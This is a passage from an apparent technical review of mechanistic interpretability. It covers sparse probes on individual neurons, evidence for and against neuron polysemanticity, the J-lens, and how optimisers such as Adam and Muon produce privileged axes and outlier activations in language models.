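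### The random-rotation control

Researchers can check k-sparse probes with a random rotation, as they can L1 probes. They rotate the activations, rank the new coordinates in the same way, and refit the probe to see whether it needs more coordinates than before to reach the same accuracy.

In a layer of 8,192 neurons with independent noise of equal size, a concept that shifts one neuron by four standard deviations can be read from that neuron with 98% accuracy. A random rotation spreads the shift over all the coordinates, and even the best of them moves by only about 0.18 standard deviations, which gives 54% accuracy. If a shift of the same total length is instead spread equally over all the neurons, the best neuron gives 51% and the best rotated coordinate again gives 54%, so the rotation reduces accuracy only for the localised concept.

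In real activations, coordinates are correlated and many things in the text vary with the concept. A rotated coordinate can therefore do much better than 54%, so the control has to use the same data as the original probe.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of this control for compound words in four early layers of Pythia-1B. They multiplied the activations by random matrices, which stretch the space as well as rotate it, and averaged the results over five matrices. In each basis, they fitted one-coordinate probes to the 100 coordinates with the largest differences of means and compared the 50 best. Individual neurons had higher F1 scores than the random combinations, and k-sparse probes generally had a lower loss on neurons. They plot the results as curves and don't report an average size for the advantage. They think the test understates the advantage, because the probes only had to distinguish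 a compound from phrases that shared one of its words.

They also compared the k selected neurons with k random directions for all their categories of concept. This is a weaker control because only the neurons were selected for their relation to the concept, so they could outperform the random directions even if neuron axes were no better than any others.

### Choosing neurons without labels

A ranking based on labelled examples, like the difference of means, picks up anything that differs between the two sets of texts besides the concept itself. Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open-weight models without labels in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme. For each neuron, they had the passages that activated it most, an automated description, and a readout from the J-lens, which uses a model's internal activations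 to decode what it is likely to say (Makwana, 2026, *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*). Either an agent running on Anthropic's Claude or a simple similarity search then picked the neurons that matched the concept.

This procedure considers both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream, which can differ. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were always active on punctuation at the end of a sentence and whose output vectors made most capitalised words more likely to come next.

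The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers' lead is unsurprising, because they can learn to cancel interference from other concepts, while a neuron's weights are fixed.

The neurons did better at steering, where adding their output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as Shone and Dunlap's trained alternatives did. A trained steering vector can point anywhere in the residual stream, while this method is limited to one fixed vector per neuron. The result suggests that these fixed vectors already include useful directions for many concepts. It does not show that a concept belongs to the chosen neuron alone, since other neurons may add similar vectors.

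The method also depends on how well a description captures a neuron. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Another model used a neuron's description to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether the neuron would be active in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which is an easy test for the same reason that random words are poor counterexamples for "politician". Some concepts may also be hard to match with words. When Makwana used a J-lens to turn a few words into steering vectors for a small model, the vectors worked well for writing in capitals but were brittle for more complex behaviour.

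*ExpertLens* uses an existing steering method to select neurons for concepts such as "cat". The resulting representations are stable across models and datasets, so the selection is less likely to depend on the quirks of one set of texts.

### Activation ranges

A linear probe on a single neuron can only separate high activations from low ones. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that a concept may instead correspond to a range in the middle. They use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of a layer's output, so their results concern the residual stream, not MLP neurons. When they grouped texts by topic, sentiment or emotion, each coordinate's activations within a group formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. On the coordinates with the highest activations, the distributions for different concepts often overlapped little.

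For example, one coordinate of Llama-3.2-3B had a range of values typical of news about science and technology. Articles near the middle of this range were about microprocessors and similar subjects. Those near the top also included business terms such as "subscription plans", and those near the bottom also included sport and world news.

Suppose, for example, that a coordinate averages −2 for sport, 0 for science and 2 for business, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the three topics are equally common. Classifying values between −1 and 1 as science is 97% accurate. A linear probe on this coordinate can only apply a single threshold, and no threshold does better than the 67% achieved by always answering "not science". The mean for science also equals the combined mean for the other two topics, so ranking coordinates by difference of means gives this one a score of zero. A k-sparse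 probe could therefore overlook this coordinate, even though a slightly more flexible classifier can read the concept from it almost perfectly.

The problem is less serious when other coordinates arrange the topics differently. In Llama-3.2-3B, business articles fell in the middle of a second coordinate's range, and articles about software and technology fell towards the top. If science and technology lie at the upper end of that coordinate, one threshold on it may be enough. A linear probe works if some weighted sum of its k coordinates puts the concept at one end.

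Haider and colleagues tested whether the models depended on the ranges by setting activations in the second-to-last layer to zero. They zeroed either whole coordinates or only the values within 2.5 standard deviations of a coordinate's mean for the target concept. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on the target concept and on the others.

| Model and dataset | Whole coordinates: target | Whole coordinates: others | Ranges: target | Ranges: others |
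|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

Removing ranges damaged the target concept about as much as removing whole neurons did, and damaged other concepts less. The damage to other concepts was small in GPT-2, which had extra training on these tasks, but still severe in Llama, which had none, so the ranges in Llama were far from exclusive to one concept. Part of the advantage may come from setting fewer activations to zero. None of these interventions was local, since they involved half of GPT-2's coordinates and 30% of Llama's.

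The middle range of activations may matter less for MLP neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in the Qwen model had most of their influence at extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92% of activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But when a concept can push a gated neuron to either extreme, a single threshold detects at most one of the two cases. A probe on the activation's absolute value could detect both.

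## Do individual neurons stand for single concepts?

Most interpretability researchers have long believed that few neurons stand for single concepts. Even if a probe can accurately detect a concept from one neuron, that neuron may also respond to many things that the labelled texts did not include. In 2026, researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic published evidence that neurons are much easier to interpret than the long-held view implies. Other researchers have since questioned how broadly that evidence applies.

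### Why neurons seemed hopeless

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also described a car detector that passed its signal to several dog detectors in the next layer. They concluded that the network had stored "car" in superposition among the dog neurons, and that later neurons could recover it. 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, that researchers thought people could understand only about 5% of the neurons in the network's last layer.

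Two projects from 2023 also found many neurons in language models hard to interpret, as Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay. Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Cammarata started a project that explained neurons automatically. Of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, 5,203 (1.7%) had good explanations, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

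Scores like these could be low because the neurons are polysemantic or because the methods for explaining them are poor. Much of the new work argues for the second explanation.

### Small circuits of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They used pairs of examples, such as "The parents" and "The parent". For "The parents", they measured the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Harder examples put another noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

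To test a circuit, they let its units vary normally and fixed all other units of the same kind at their average activations. They then computed

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none)),

where m is the difference in scores, m(full) comes from the intact model and m(none) from a model with every unit fixed. They also measured completeness by fixing only the units in the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the same work. Suppose that the intact model prefers "are" by 4 points and that the preference disappears when every unit is fixed. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 points, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model still prefers "are" by 1 point without the circuit, the completeness is 0.25.

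Arora and colleagues chose the units by estimating each one's effect, multiplying the difference in its activation between the paired sentences by the gradient of m. If a neuron's activation is 2 higher for "parents" than for "parent", and each unit of activation raises m by 0.3, its estimated effect is 0.6. They used 300 pairs of each type to choose the units and 40 others to test them.

Earlier comparisons understated how useful neurons are, partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neurons' activations. Each neuron's output vector spreads its effect over 4,096 coordinates. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. The remaining difference between neurons and sparse autoencoders came from how researchers estimated effects. The usual method averages gradients at several points between two activations, which gives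 noisy results in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations and then computes a single gradient.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and a sparse autoencoder needed about as many units. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at every token. Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require two steps, such as finding the state that contains a city and then naming that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

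These results show that a few neurons can control a behaviour, but not that each neuron stands for one concept. Each of the 200 neurons could also take part in many unrelated computations, and the test would not reveal this because every example is about verb agreement. The results count against the idea that models spread every concept thinly over thousands of neurons, because a circuit of 200 would then fail.

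### The cat and car neuron

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes that *Zoom In* misread both of its examples. Researchers used to study a neuron in an image model by generating an image that maximised its activation. The training data contained so many cats and dogs that these images often included whiskers or fur, even for neurons that did not specifically detect animals. 高 explains that Cammarata's team kept the activations from generated images closer to those from real images. The team also looked at what made each neuron's activation most negative.

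With these methods, the cat and car neuron appeared to detect V shapes. It responded to a fox's pointed face, the front of a car, flames and jets of water from a fireboat, while round shapes such as balls and wheels made its activation negative. The supposed dog neurons detected symmetrical objects facing the camera. A car seen from the front fits that description, and its signal then passed to separate circuits for classifying cars and dogs. Cammarata found no later neuron that recovered "car" from the combination and knows of no other published circuit that shows superposition in this way.

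Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to the network's architecture. When the team retrained the network with newer architectural features, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. The team also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, they should have combined unrelated concepts instead. In one test, the team reduced a layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. One of the ten responded to curves and rings, replacing ten neurons that had detected curves at different angles.

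This is good evidence against the original interpretation of InceptionV1, but weaker evidence about language models. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, superposition appeared only when features were sparsely active. Curves are common in images, whereas many facts and names are extremely rare in text. A small layer that detects curves might therefore merge its detectors even if a language model would use superposition for rare facts.

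### What "90% clean" means

Cammarata's best-known claim about language models concerns Qwen3-32B, which has gated neurons. Cammarata's team interpreted each neuron's two poles, its positive and negative activations, separately.

In preliminary audits, the team estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3.

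Even if the 90% estimate is right, fewer than 90% of neurons may stand for a single concept. If a neuron's positive and negative poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main function at both poles, and those two functions could differ. For example, one neuron activates positively for V shapes and negatively for round shapes. These shapes are opposites in some sense, but a probe for round objects would have to look for the neuron's negative activations.

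The percentages also depend on how many weak activations the researchers include. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and less strongly to other voyages and steam engines. The team's tool also reported unrelated functions for this neuron because it examined only the text before each activation. In many of these cases, the next word was "boat". Cammarata therefore describes the percentages as a rough guide and the essay as a working hypothesis.

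Cammarata explains many apparently polysemantic neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history shows how the inputs are related, whereas superposition would combine concepts only because they rarely interfere with each other.

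Although we can understand how this neuron developed, it could still be a poor probe for "do it yourself". The neuron also responds to "iy", so a probe that used only this neuron would have low precision if "iy" were much more common than the phrase.

### Modes and descriptions

The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its MLPs into smaller networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A shared expert also processes every token. In the test that raised the model's loss by 2.9%, Tigges and colleagues kept, for each token, the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations in each layer's selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. They left the shared expert unchanged.

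If the original loss were 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the probability the model gives the correct next token would fall to about 94% of its previous value, on a geometric average. That is a small change for a deletion of this size. But average loss can change little even when the deletion does large damage to a few tokens or a rare skill.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier parts of the model caused each of a neuron's strong activations and which later neurons used the result. They grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Activations on passages about different topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in processing them. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, and the others had only a few. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

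The number of modes depends partly on how the method groups the circuits, so it needs a baseline. Tigges and colleagues include baselines that use random directions, each of which is a weighted sum of many neurons. If individual neurons are the natural units, a random direction should mix their functions. If random directions had as few modes as neurons, the small number would reflect the grouping method and would not support using neurons as the units of analysis.

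Tigges and colleagues tested the agents' descriptions in two ways besides predicting whether a neuron was active in a passage. In the first, another model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation at each token. Among strong activations, the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the largest repair the test allowed. In the second, a model could use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

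A description that passes the writing test identifies something that strongly activates the neuron, but it may be incomplete. A description of the Colorado neuron that left out tornadoes might pass easily. Simulation is a harder test because it also penalises activations that the description fails to predict, although missing a rare mode would have little effect on the average. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

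### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Researchers have usually labelled a neuron by the texts that activate it, but *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks mainly at its output. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why this can matter. It is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron helps the model produce the name "John", which an automated description of the activating texts does not mention.

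To read a neuron's output vector, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains how the lens works. A researcher makes a small change to the residual stream at one layer and measures how the final layer changes. The average effect over many positions and texts is a matrix J. Multiplying J by the matrix U, which the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores, gives

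change in token scores ≈ U J (a × v),

where a is a neuron's activation and v is its output vector.

Suppose UJv is −2 for "John" and 0.1 for "Mary". An activation of −3 raises the score for "John" by 6 and lowers the score for "Mary" by 0.3, so the neuron promotes "John" even though its output vector points away from "John". The real "John" neuron works like this, because only its negative activations are large enough to matter.

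Bricken and colleagues give an example of one neuron that is active in two unrelated situations where different tokens should come next. That neuron would have to promote both tokens whenever it was active, and the J-lens should show both. But Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This finding is about individual cases, so a neuron could still add one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative.

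The J-lens measures effects on words, so it may also miss a neuron that changes how the model processes a text without promoting any particular word. Its results depend on the texts used to calculate J, and averaging can hide effects that occur only in certain contexts. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions add so much noise that they distort the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, calculates a separate matrix for each group of similar activations and learns how much weight to give each group.

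Averaging over contexts matters because of a disagreement within Anthropic's publications. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume, but do not test, that each neuron contributes to several features and that its contribution depends on context. A neuron's output vector is fixed, but later layers may respond to different parts of it in different texts. An average over texts would show only the combined effect.

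Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This suggests that most layers share a set of directions, even though the concepts in the residual stream change as the model processes a text.

Facts were less localised. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model gave the wrong answer to a factual question, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. For instance, a model might retrieve a country's capital by combining neurons for the country, its language and capital cities in general, without any single neuron representing the fact.

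### The number of neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, inneratom-ai capped the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep at each token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model had 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it had to keep about 20 times as many. The number kept also rose with model size in the other three families of dense models, which use all of their MLP neurons for every token.

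| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also looks less sparse if the count includes the shared expert. Their rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. If the rule instead ranks all the active neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same limit on loss.

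In mixture-of-experts models, each expert's neurons seem to respond to a narrow range of tokens, but this may be because the router already sends similar tokens to that expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The router may be responsible for much of the selectivity in those models. This result may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the current token.

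The figure of 286,000 neurons is consistent with the 200 that Arora and colleagues found, because they held the other neurons at their average activations instead of setting them to zero, and because choosing between "is" and "are" is one small part of predicting a token. A person may be able to follow the neurons behind one choice but not everything the model does at that token.

The count also doesn't show whether individual neurons are polysemantic, because a model could need 286,000 neurons with one function each or 1,000 with hundreds each. The study challenges the claim that neurons give a short description of a large model's computation, but it doesn't settle whether the 90% estimate is right. inneratom-ai plans to test that estimate by labelling neurons.

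### New texts and flexible labels

The choice of texts limits all these findings. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on gibberish, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, system prompts or patterns the model must learn from the prompt. As a useful minimum standard, the essay proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

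A neuron can seem to have one function because its others are rare. Suppose a second function appears once in 100 million tokens. A sample of 10 million tokens would probably not contain it. A corpus of 10 billion tokens would contain about 100 examples, but a summary of the neuron's activations might still leave them out because there are thousands of others.

Researchers can also make a neuron seem to stand for a single concept by choosing a broader label. "Cat faces and car fronts" sounds like two concepts, while "V shapes" sounds like one. The broader label is justified here because it also covers flames and water jets, which do activate the neuron. A vague label such as "things with edges" would cover the same images but wrongly predict activations on many others. Testing whether a label predicts activations, as Tigges and colleagues emphasise, is therefore more convincing than counting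 labels. A harder test than random text would use inputs that resemble the description but should not activate the neuron, such as round faces for the V-shape neuron.

Much of the evidence comes from short, well-defined tasks, such as choosing a verb or recalling a fact. It is less clear that neurons can explain more complex behaviour. The falsehood probes in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* needed about 1,024 neurons. Newer models may represent falsehood in fewer, but results about verb agreement or the name "John" cannot show that they do.

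### Neurons and the residual stream may differ

These views could both be partly right. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a well-trained model near its full capacity to use something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons.

One reason is that the residual stream has to compress more. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons add their output vectors to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so most of these vectors must overlap with others.

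Overlap between concepts' directions causes noise, and Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would cause too much. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/64. If 100 other concepts are present at strength 1, their combined interference with a given concept has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A reading along the concept's direction is then about 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, give or take 0.16, so a threshold of 0.5 is almost always right. With 1,000 other concepts, the standard deviation rises to 0.49 and the accuracy falls to 84%. If each neuron also mixed several concepts, errors from both sources would reach later layers. The model could correct some of them, but Linsefors thinks the correction would probably not be worthwhile.

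Linsefors also cites VPD, Goodfire's method for dividing a model's weights into subcomponents. VPD finds fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas a model with superposition in its neurons should have more computations than neurons. This evidence depends on VPD finding all the subcomponents, but it could miss some or merge several into one.

The three neurons that jointly identified "social security" in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* are evidence against Linsefors's view. Cammarata might say that the other phrases that activated each neuron share something researchers have not noticed. Someone could test this by applying the newer methods to the same neurons and checking whether a single description of a neuron predicts its response to phrases that were not used to write the description.

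If Linsefors is right, a sparse probe works best on the MLP's neurons, because the concepts they compute should mostly lie along a few neuron axes. The probe may still need other neurons to cancel correlated noise, and it cannot find a concept that another part of the model computes. In the residual stream, the same concept's direction is the neuron's output vector, which may have thousands of nonzero coordinates, and an accurate probe may point in a different direction.

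Overlap between concepts also limits how much linear probes can recover from the residual stream. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, but its residual stream has only 5,376 dimensions. Linear probes can read many individual concepts, but no set of probes can recover 286,000 independent activations from 5,376 numbers.

The random-rotation control would help test this account. For concepts that neurons compute, randomly rotating the activations should make sparse probes much worse on the neurons but affect them little on the residual stream, unless training has also made the residual stream's axes special.

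## Does the optimiser that trained the model push concepts onto particular coordinates?

Training often makes the residual stream's axes differ from other directions, and most of the evidence suggests that the cause is Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Models trained with Adam tend to have a few coordinates with extremely large activations. Researchers have only begun to test the separate question of whether concepts lie on particular coordinates.

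### Why the residual stream should have no special axes

The transformer architecture gives the residual stream no special axes, because the weights that read from it and write to it can compensate for any rotation. Each concept should therefore point in an effectively random direction, with about 1/√d of its length on each of the d coordinates, or about 0.03 in a stream with 1,280 dimensions.

In an MLP, by contrast, the activation function makes the neurons' axes special. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

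### Outlier coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that some residual coordinates in large transformers consistently had values up to 20 times as large as any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these extreme values line up with coordinates. In a typical layer of the 200-million-parameter model they studied, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates went above 6 or below −6 at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

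To avoid relying on a threshold, they measured kurtosis. For one token's activation, with coordinates xᵢ and mean μ,

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − μ)²)².

The coordinates of a random direction, or of a sum of concepts in random directions, look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The activations of a model without special axes should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3. The real model's kurtosis was far higher at most layers, but randomly rotating its activations brought it down to almost exactly 3.

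If the mean is zero, the effective number of coordinates is d divided by the kurtosis, which is why a random direction scores d/3. Suppose 999 coordinates are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and one more has the value 20. The kurtosis is then about 83 and the effective number of coordinates is 12, compared with about 333 without the outlier. That one coordinate accounts for 29% of the activation's squared length.

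### Ruling out other causes

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah first suspected that the outliers came from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block. The standard version subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, and both steps depend on the axes. They replaced this version with one that divides the whole vector by its root mean square and multiplies it by a single learned number. The model performed just as well, and the outliers remained.

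Limited numerical precision does not seem to explain why models favour particular coordinates. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small signals on separate coordinates. If it did, rotating all the matrices of a trained model should have raised its loss, but when the team tried this, the loss hardly changed.

They then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all the layers used the same rotation, the residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, and the outliers appeared instead along the axes in which the layers stored their weights. When every layer used a different rotation, the outliers nearly disappeared. All these models predicted text about equally well. The outliers therefore seem to follow the axes of the stored weights and to depend on many layers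 sharing those axes.

Adam was the strongest remaining explanation, because it scales the update to each stored weight separately. Elhage and colleagues drew this conclusion only tentatively, since they could have missed another mechanism.

### How Adam depends on the axes

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (2, 1). With learning rate η, gradient descent moves the weights by −η(2, 1), while Adam's first step is −η(1, 1). If we rotate the weights by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.71, 2.12). Gradient descent now moves by −η(0.71, 2.12), which is −η(2, 1) after we rotate back. Adam still moves by −η(1, 1), but rotating this back gives −η(1.41, 0), which changes only the first of the original weights.

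Gradient descent is "rotation-equivariant", which means that rotating the starting weights rotates the whole course of training with them. Random starting weights usually have no preferred axes, so if the architecture has none either, gradient descent cannot favour any. Adam can, because it scales each coordinate separately, using the squares of that coordinate's gradients. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that Adam is equivariant only under rotations that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. A variant with one shared scale for all the weights is rotation-equivariant, so Adam's preference for particular axes comes from the separate scaling rather than from adaptive scaling in general.

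Singh also showed the effect in transformers. An attention head compares tokens using two matrices, and only their product matters, so applying the same rotation to both doesn't change what the model computes. Singh trained pairs of models that initially differed only by such a rotation. Under gradient descent, each pair stayed equivalent apart from rounding errors. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products differed by 56% of their size.

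### Training the same model with different optimisers

In 2024, two researchers compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a small batch of texts. They trained a transformer with 12 million parameters on synthetic children's stories. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of its activations rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD and momentum, which averages recent gradients. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

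In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. They also introduced OrthoAdam, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step, and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam still scales coordinates separately, but along axes unrelated to the model's. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others.

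| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without momentum) | 70.5 | 302 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 18 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 44 | 26.8 |

All five models had two changes to the architecture, and OrthoAdam worked much less well without them. One was normalisation with a single learned scale. When each coordinate had its own scale, kurtosis was 230 with Adam and 381 with OrthoAdam. Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers can persist without per-coordinate scales, and Kaul and colleagues showed that they can also persist when the optimiser no longer treats the coordinate axes as special. Either source of special axes may be enough to produce outliers, so both have to be removed.

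The other change was to the softmax function, which makes each attention head's weights add up to 1. A head with nothing useful to attend to puts most of its weight on the first token, and that token develops the most extreme activations. Adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax lets a head attend to almost nothing. In a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two changes together reduced average kurtosis from 352 to 3 on tokens after the first, without making the model's predictions worse.

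A kurtosis of 3 shows that no coordinate stands out, but activations may still be large along a direction that lies between the axes. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the typical largest activation on those tokens fell from 7,051 to 132. A rotation alone could produce a similar drop, since spreading a single value of 7,051 evenly over 2,000 coordinates would leave about 158 on each. OrthoAdam may therefore have removed the large activations or only moved them off the axes.

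### Muon

Some developers of large language models now use Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. If the averaged gradient is UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix Σ contains their strengths (the singular values), Muon updates the weights with UVᵀ, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. If the singular values are 10, 1 and 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the strongest direction as along the weakest, while Muon moves them equally far along all three. Rotating the gradient rotates Muon's update in the same way, so Muon should not favour any coordinate axis.

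Many models are trained with both Muon and Adam. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, note that the usual implementation of Muon trains the word embeddings and the output matrix with Adam. Both connect directly to the residual stream, so a model described as trained with Muon may still have special axes. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports slightly lower activation kurtosis for Muon than for Adam on four benchmarks, and slightly higher kurtosis on another.

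Most research on Muon has looked at other properties. In language models with 160 million parameters, Wang and colleagues found that the singular values of the weight matrices were more even with Muon than with Adam. The models trained with Muon also did better on facts that were rare in the training data. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank of activations, which is roughly the number of directions they spread across. It averaged 16.0 across the layers of a GPT-2 model trained with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. The Muon model was also more robust to misspelled text and had lower perplexity after further training on new tasks.

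These features are not better in every respect. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained small transformers on a task with skips of 1, 2, 3, −2 and −3, then tested them on a skip of −1. The model trained with SGD handled the new skip, but the one trained with Muon did not.

None of this shows whether Muon or Adam puts concepts on particular coordinates. Rotating a matrix leaves its singular values and effective rank unchanged, so both can be the same in a model with one concept per coordinate as in a model with every concept spread over all coordinates. Ruan and colleagues trained linear probes to predict image classes and next tokens, but each probe could use every coordinate.

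### Outliers, unusual axes and concepts

A large outlier, an axis with unusual statistics and a concept on an axis are three different things. A coordinate with the value 50 on every token is an outlier, but its value can't be used to tell one text from another. Kaul and colleagues suspect that real outlier coordinates are similar, because the same ones are large whatever the input. If every coordinate were either 1 or −1, the axes would have unusual statistics, with a kurtosis near 1, but no coordinate would be an outlier. A concept could still be a pattern across all of them.

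Concepts can also lie on coordinates without raising the kurtosis. If each coordinate represents exactly one concept and the concepts' strengths all follow the same Gaussian distribution, the kurtosis is 3, as it would be in a model with no special axes. Kurtosis is therefore not evidence either way about whether concepts lie on coordinates.

Some researchers use similar terms for other properties. In *Adam or Gauss-Newton?*, Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) use "basis alignment" for how well an optimiser's axes match the directions in which the loss curves. They show that when the match is poor, Adam can train faster than the Gauss–Newton method, which uses information about that curvature. They did not study where concepts lie. Guda calls the direction of a model's predicted next token a "privileged anchor", but this direction changes with the prediction and need not line up with a coordinate.

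### Testing concepts on coordinates

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They studied the residual streams of 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They tested whether single coordinates could distinguish correct from incorrect endings on invented words, grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and true from false categories, such as a caterpillar as an "insect" or a "gem". They also tested single coordinates against people's ratings of words for sensory and emotional qualities.

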